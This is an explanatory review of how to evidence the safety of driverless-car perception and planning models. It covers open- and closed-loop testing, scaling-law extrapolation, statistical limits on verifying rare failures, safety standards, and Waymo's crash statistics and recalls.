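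These results link prediction errors to bad plans by experiment, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The numbers are small, and the researchers judged the plans without having the car carry them out. The models also received the true positions of other vehicles, so the study does not measure what happens when a detector misses one. It does show that a model with correct positions can still plan badly if it identifies too late which vehicle matters.

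Another test suggests that the models rely on other traffic in the wrong way. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier, the cars left the road more often, probably because the training data contains few empty roads. The effect shrank with more data but did not disappear.

### Fewer collisions with a larger open-loop error

Open-loop error can also rise while driving becomes safer. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) turned ordinary recordings into emergencies by adding a vehicle on a collision course, then calculated a path that avoids it by braking or swerving. They used 100 of these scenes, mixed with ordinary ones, to further train two existing driving models, and tested both in a different simulator with 2,000 runs per version.

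| Model | Open-loop error in emergencies, before | After | Closed-loop collisions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 1.97 m | 2.39 m | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| UniAD | 16.77 m | 1.99 m | 66.7% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive's open-loop error rose by a fifth, but its collisions fell by nearly half. UniAD's open-loop error fell by almost 90%, but its collision rate hardly changed. One reason for such mismatches is that an emergency can have several safe solutions. If the car brakes in the reference path but the model swerves safely around the obstacle, the test records a large error.

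SparseDrive chooses from a list of standard paths, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive ones to its original 18. The longer list alone raised the collision rate to 57.0% of runs, so the improvement came from the training. They suspect that UniAD gained less because it has no such list, but they did not test this. They also kept the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed-loop tests, after two of five rounds of training, so the drop to 28.2% may somewhat overstate the improvement.

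Better perception explains little of the drop. Before the extra training, SparseDrive usually detected the other vehicle but still hit it. The researchers did not retrain the image encoder or the detector. In the closed-loop tests, the share of observations in which SparseDrive detected the threatening vehicle rose by about three percentage points, from 93.5% to 96.7%, while the collision rate fell by 24 points. The rise in detection probably occurred because the car now approached the vehicle differently.

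Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, found a similar mismatch without a simulator. They used human reviewers and AI models to check planned paths in 151 unusual scenes for dangers that the human driver's path did not have. The planner with the lowest average distance error (2.44 metres) added a danger in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the planner with the highest (2.62 metres). Their definition of danger includes poor-quality driving, but the order was the same for collision risks alone, at 17% and 9%. Distance error ignores direction, so an error of half a metre towards a cyclist counts the same as one of half a metre away from the cyclist.

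After the extra training, SparseDrive did worse on standard recorded scenes of ordinary driving. Its error after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and the share of its planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. As with adversarial training, even a small increase in ordinary collisions could cancel out the benefit, because emergencies are so rare. Only closed-loop tests of ordinary driving could show whether the increase is real.

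## Predicting and verifying very low failure rates

Most of the simulated cars described so far failed in at least several percent of scenarios. A car on public roads must fail far less often, and a developer who aims for one missed pedestrian in a million can test for a long time without seeing a miss. The developer can estimate such a low rate by fitting a scaling law to the errors of smaller models and extrapolating it, or by testing the finished model directly.

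### Choosing a curve by its predictions

Researchers usually choose a scaling law's constants to fit the measured errors as closely as possible. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, showed that the closest fit can give a poor forecast. They pre-trained a Vision Transformer on Google's private JFT-300M collection and measured its ImageNet error with ten labeled images per class. They fitted a power law with a floor to the results for up to 500 million training images, counting repeats, and used it to predict the errors for one to two billion images.

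Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the early results almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fit best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions. The higher exponent was the more cautious choice because it came with a higher error floor, and so predicted higher errors at large scale.

The researchers therefore recommend judging a law by how well it predicts results left out of the fit. In their own comparison, they fitted the lower half of each curve and predicted the upper half, so the predictions reached only twice as far as the data. They also proposed a new formula:

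(E − E∞) / (E₀ − E)^α = β·x^(−c).

E∞ is the error floor and E₀ is the error of random guessing. With α = 0, the formula is the ordinary power law. A larger α lets the curve start out flat, while the model does little better than guessing, before it follows a power law. Of the four formulas compared, this one gave the best predictions in more than 70% of 72 image classification tests.

### Curves whose slope changes

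Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that bend one or more times. With a single bend it is

E = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

The constant a is the floor and b sets the height of the curve. The exponent is c₀ before the bend and c₀ + c₁ after it. The bend lies at scale d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. If c₁ is negative enough, the error rises after the bend, so the formula can describe "double descent", in which a larger model temporarily does worse before further growth helps again. On the same collection of image tests, the new formula predicted best in 69% of cases, compared with 14% for the formula from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Some of its predictions extended more than ten times beyond the fitted data.

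The formula can't predict a sharp bend well beyond the data. When x is far below d, the last factor is almost exactly 1, so the measurements contain practically no information about c₁. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods produce a single best estimate. A Bayesian method can instead give a range of plausible curves, which better reflects the uncertainty, but the range depends on prior assumptions about which bends are plausible.

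### Three curves that match the same measurements

In an invented example, a developer trains detectors on 1, 10 and 100 units of data and counts how many pedestrians each one misses. The table shows three curves that fit the results, each giving misses per million pedestrians for x units of data. The first is 10,000·x^(−0.5). The second is 9,900·x^(−0.521) + 100, which has a floor of 100 misses per million, or 0.01%. The third matches the first up to 1,000 units, where its exponent changes from −0.5 to −0.1.

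| Units of training data | No floor | Small floor | Later bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 (measured) | 3,162 | 3,085 | 3,162 |
| 100 (measured) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 182 | 251 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 125 | 200 |

At 10 units, a test with 100,000 pedestrians would find about 316 misses if the first curve were right and 308 if the second were. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 18, so the test could not show which curve was right. With 1,000 times more data than the largest measured run, the first curve's prediction differs from the second's by a factor of four and from the third's by a factor of six. To reach one miss per million, the developer would need a million times more data than in the largest run if the first curve were right, but no amount would be enough if the second were.

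Fits to real data are far too imprecise to detect a floor of 0.01%. When Nezhurina and colleagues changed the learning rate schedule, the fitted floor for one of their image classifiers rose by 12 percentage points. Forecasts can also be too optimistic even when they extrapolate only a short way, as NVIDIA's were when it predicted how much driving data its models would need.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining scaling laws with stress tests, because scaling laws may not capture rare failures. A developer could also fit a separate curve to the misses that matter most, but estimating each point requires observing enough of those misses, so the measured points will lie where failures are still fairly common.

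### Three million pedestrians without a miss

Direct testing avoids the choice of curve. If a model misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that a model misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million takes about 3 million encounters without a miss. One miss during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters, and two misses raise it to 6.3 million.

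*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The 95% is not the probability that the model is safe.

A model has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A model that misses one pedestrian in 3 million has only a 37% chance of getting through 3 million encounters without a miss, compared with 90% for a model that misses one in 30 million.

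Public datasets are much too small for such a test. The Waymo Open Dataset contains about 23,000 individual pedestrians, so even a perfect result would show only that a detector misses fewer than one in about 7,700. For its 620 cyclists, the limit would be about one in 200.

The 3/n rule also depends on three conditions:

- The encounters must be independent. A developer who counted 50 frames of each pedestrian separately would reach 3 million after only 60,000 pedestrians.
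- The encounters must match the conditions in which the car will drive. If one pedestrian in 50 appears at night, 3 million encounters include 60,000 at night, which can only show a night-time miss rate below one in 20,000.
- The testers must know about every pedestrian. If an automatic labeler and the detector both overlook somebody, the encounter never enters the count.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

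*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to whole cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

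| To show with 95% confidence | Fatalities | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

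The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. For fatalities, that test would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Testing for crashes requires far fewer miles, but a low crash rate does not prove a low fatality rate.

Estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. If a model misses one pedestrian in a million, measuring a single point on a scaling curve this precisely takes about 96 million encounters with pedestrians. Measuring a safer model takes even more, because it fails less often.

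Kalra and Paddock call their figures optimistic, partly because they assume that human drivers' fatality rate is fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Driverless fleets have since covered hundreds of millions of miles, but developers have kept changing the software.

### Evidence after retraining

These calculations assume that the model stays the same. Retraining can change all of its parameters, and a model with fewer errors overall can still miss pedestrians that the previous version detected. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Under this rule, a developer who retrained every month would have to collect 3 million new encounters every month.

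Throwing away all the earlier evidence is probably too strict if there are good reasons to think that the new situation is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much old evidence is worth in that case. In their example, a car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor starts with two beliefs:

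- The failure rate is at most one in 10,000 scenarios, with 80% confidence for each season.
- Summer is no more dangerous than winter, with 90% confidence.

The method considers every probability distribution that fits the assessor's starting beliefs and reports the least favourable result. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raise that confidence to 89.9%, which is only as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would have added. Further winter scenarios add less and less, because the starting beliefs limit how much winter evidence can help.

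In this framework, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. A scaling trend could help support the belief that a larger model is no worse than the one it replaces. But the larger model must be no worse on dangerous failures in the places where the car drives, and a curve of average error is weak evidence of that.

### Comparing the old and new model

A regression test runs the old and new models on the same recordings and lists every case in which the result changed. Suppose the old model misses 100 of a million recorded pedestrians, and the new one detects 60 of those but misses 20 that the old one detected, for a total of 60 misses. If the models were equally good, the 80 changes would split roughly evenly, so a split of 60 to 20 is strong evidence of an improvement. Engineers can also inspect the 20 new misses, which they couldn't identify from the totals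 alone.

The comparison is fair only if neither model trained on the recordings and the recordings include ordinary cases. If they contain only the old model's failures, the new model cannot do worse, and any new mistakes will go unnoticed. Even a fair test provides little evidence of which model is better once both miss about one pedestrian in a million, because a million recordings would then contain only one or two misses.

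### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than they occur on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) expresses the overall failure rate as a sum over types of scenario, multiplying how often each type occurs by how often the car fails in it. This is like the earlier formula for risk, but without the severity of harm. For example, if a child runs out from behind a van in one of 100,000 encounters and the car fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated cases, this situation contributes one failure per million encounters. A thousand simulations can give an estimate that would otherwise take millions of encounters.

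The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of each situation. If children run out three times as often as the developer thinks, that situation contributes three times as much to the true failure rate as estimated. Situations that nobody included add nothing to the estimate, however dangerous they are.

Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose one case in ten comes within two metres of a collision, one in ten of those comes within one metre, and so on. After six steps, the probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each step needs perhaps a thousand simulations. The method requires a score for how close each case is to failure, which is hard to define for a perception error. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning the pattern of failures from data instead of designing the score by hand.

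Searching for failures is a different task from estimating their rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. Finding and fixing many failures may do little for safety if they hardly ever occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

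The simulator also needs testing. In an illustrative example from the same paper, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after the developer improves it so that it produces near misses in 2.9% of scenarios.

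The developer then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a failure rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This precision applies only to the simulator. The test allowed the simulator's rate to differ from the road estimate by two percentage points, more than half of that estimate. For failures as rare as one in a million, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produced none would also pass. Zhao and colleagues therefore want additional evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound. They also point out that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing quite different failures.

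### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a developer can measure changes in their rate much sooner. If a fleet has one crash for every 1,000 near misses and a new model halves the near misses, the crash rate should also halve, as long as the ratio stays the same. But a larger model could change the ratio. For instance, it might detect more pedestrians slightly late, which causes near misses, and still fail to detect the same few pedestrians at all.

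Extreme value theory relies less on a fixed ratio. It fits a curve to the closest encounters, such as those with the shortest time to a collision, and extends the curve to zero, where a collision occurs. This extrapolation works only if crashes develop in the same way as near misses. A car that brakes late for a pedestrian may come steadily closer to a collision as conditions get worse. But if the car never detects the pedestrian, it does not brake at all, and its close encounters with other pedestrians may not help predict that failure.

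The records also have to show the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. They found that if a log records the monitor's failures but doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, the resulting safety claims can be dangerously optimistic, even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

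Interventions are also hard to assess. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, the developer has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in cars even though no part is broken, such as a perception model overlooking a pedestrian in low sun. ISO (2022) defines the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the developer has to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

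Developers set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much remaining risk is tolerable, and a validation target. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes the target as the hours or representative miles of testing needed to show that the car meets the criterion. For example, if the criterion were one dangerous error per million hours, the 3/n rule would give a target of 3 million hours without such an error.

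ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI. In the introduction, ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building a separate safety argument for each project. Its topics include the role of numerical targets, collecting data from cars in use, and revalidating and reapproving retrained models.

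UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision and requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The third edition also defines one type of safety performance indicator more precisely, according to UL. Meeting the standard's requirements may not be enough for an acceptable safety case, according to the scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*.

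The public summaries of these documents neither list a scaling trend as evidence of safety nor rule one out, and a developer could include one in the argument that ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 calls for. An assessor would have good reason to ask whether the curve describes dangerous failures rather than average error, and whether it correctly predicted the results of larger models before they were trained. Even a curve that did both would support only an expectation about the next model, which would still need its own validation.

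## Crash and recall records of driverless fleets

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to compare its injury crashes directly with those of human drivers. The table shows Waymo's crashes over that distance and the number human drivers would have at local crash rates.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
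|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. They include crashes that were another driver's fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. In some of the rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit a Waymo from behind, which better perception can do little to prevent.

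Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance, so by the 3/n rule even a record of no deaths would not quite prove a lower rate.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

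Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on all roads except freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence about freeway driving.

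Several choices affect the result:

- Police never hear about many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for serious injuries and airbags, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.
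- Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
- Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. The average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles. Counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

The comparison does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so the comparison is between Waymo and existing traffic. An attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. None of the five areas gets much snow.

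Waymo calculated all these figures itself. A scientific journal published earlier versions of the analysis, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and the company releases its crash and mileage data so that others can repeat the work. There is less outside analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions the newspaper's own study of federal data, in which Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because there were more of the cars.

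### Seeing and acting

A driverless car's software can fail to recognize an object or situation, or it can recognize the situation but respond wrongly. A larger perception model can directly reduce only the first kind of error.

Recall filings often contain enough detail to tell the two apart. A US recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo usually fixes by sending a software update to its own cars. The table covers five recalls in twelve months.

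| Subject | Filed | Vehicles | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Acting |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Mainly acting |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Both |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Cause not yet public |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Forgetting what the car had seen |

The first three vehicle counts come from the filings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions an early report of 3,871, which matches the June filing and may come from it. The recalls largely cover the same cars, so the counts cannot be added together.

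### School buses

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's software also has a function to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025 Waymo rolled out an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

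This was a failure to act, since the cars had already yielded to the bus. An update introduced the fault, which the previous version did not show. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault, and updated every car between 5 and 17 November.

In the incident that started the federal investigation, a stopped school bus may have hidden its own stop arms from the car. NHTSA says the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. Stop arms are on the left side of the bus.

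The school district in Austin reported five more violations that November, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

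In that case the software stopped and requested a human check when its prediction was uncertain, as selective prediction is supposed to do. The person who checked made the error. A better perception model might have helped only if its confidence had been high enough to skip the check, or if it had overridden the person's answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. The update therefore did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, the period after the update was almost a year, and the fleet was growing.

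Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

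The car detected the water, so the main failure was in its response. Perception may also have contributed, because sensors that detect the surface of water do not easily measure its depth. But a planner can allow for that by treating unknown depth as a reason to stop.

On the same day, Waymo used weather restrictions and altered maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy left perception and planning unchanged, and it proved insufficient. About two weeks after the recall, the company suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

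### Construction zones and closed lanes

Some of the freeway cases were clearly perception failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognize signs for a closed ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing attributes these seven cases to the software either failing to recognize the zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, but does not state how many cars each cause affected.

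The remedy addressed both causes. Waymo made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, raised the priority of those zones over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also gave remote assistants more ways to help and improved its handling of planned closures. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

Rivers reports eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. In early November, three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo from its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that these incidents came after the corrective actions that followed similar incidents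 in May.

Waymo has since stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and is still working on a remedy. The recurrence could mean that the June update left some zones unrecognized, that the priorities were still wrong in some situations, or that closed lanes are a separate problem. A larger perception model would help only in the first case and perhaps the third.

### An officer out of sight and a hidden child

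The recall over hand signals follows a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

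The car detected the officer's signal and followed it, but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. A frame-by-frame detection test would not reveal this fault, because the officer is not visible in the later frames. The commercial sign-recognition systems that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested avoid a similar problem by storing a sign until the car has passed it.

Sometimes a person is hidden from a car's cameras until very late. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. A car's planning software can allow for hidden children by slowing down near a school at drop-off time.

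NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2024, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A pedestrian died in one of them. Full Self-Driving is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, so its crashes are not part of the driverless record. A larger model might extract more from a hazy image or recognize sooner that visibility is too poor, but it cannot detect a pedestrian whom glare has completely hidden.

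### One fault in every car

Cars with the same software release have the same weaknesses, unlike human drivers, whose weaknesses vary. The recall filings on school buses, floods and construction zones therefore estimate that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. Copies of one model make the same errors when they receive the same input, whereas separately trained models share only some of their errors.

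As a result, failures tend to come in groups. The 13 freeway events in the June filing happened on three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. When one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. A storm can also trigger the same fault in many cars within an hour.

A fleet can have such a fault and still have a low average injury rate. Suppose the software fails every time it meets a certain situation, the situation arises once in 100,000 miles, and one failure in 1,000 injures somebody. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would fail about 2,700 times and cause about three injury crashes. Its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, which would still round to an 82% reduction from the human drivers' rate of 3.77.

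The same fault becomes serious if the fleet moves to places where the situation is more common. If the situation arose once every 1,000 miles, the fault would add one injury crash per million miles and more than double the total rate. Crash statistics from surface streets are therefore weak evidence about safety on freeways, as are statistics from dry months about safety during a season of floods.

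Shared software also makes faults easier to correct. The flood restrictions reached every car on the day of the incident, and no regulator can change the habits of thousands of human drivers that quickly. But an update can also spread a new fault, as the school-bus release did across the fleet within weeks.

### Why the records cannot isolate model size

Waymo's low crash rates are good evidence about the whole service, which includes sensors, maps, driving rules, remote assistants and decisions about where and when to drive. The crash data include miles and crashes by place but not the size of the perception model in each release. Even if they did include model size, it would be hard to link it to changes in crash rates over time, because Waymo also added cities, introduced a sixth generation of its driving system and changed its operating limits.

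Operating limits are especially misleading for this purpose. In the earlier formula for risk, they reduce how often a car meets a dangerous situation, while better perception reduces the chance that it fails in one. Taking cars off freeways eliminates incidents in freeway construction zones without making the model better at recognizing cones.

A fair test would randomly assign a small or a large model to otherwise identical cars in the same cities. Suppose the larger model lowers the injury crash rate by 20%, from 0.67 to 0.54 per million miles. Each group would have to drive about 530 million miles to give the test an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Together, the two groups would drive roughly four times the distance that Waymo had driven by June 2026.

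Replaying the recordings of the freeway incidents through models of different sizes would require far fewer resources and could show whether a larger model recognizes the cones and closure signs that a smaller one misses. The same test would reveal little about the school-bus recall, because the cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus.
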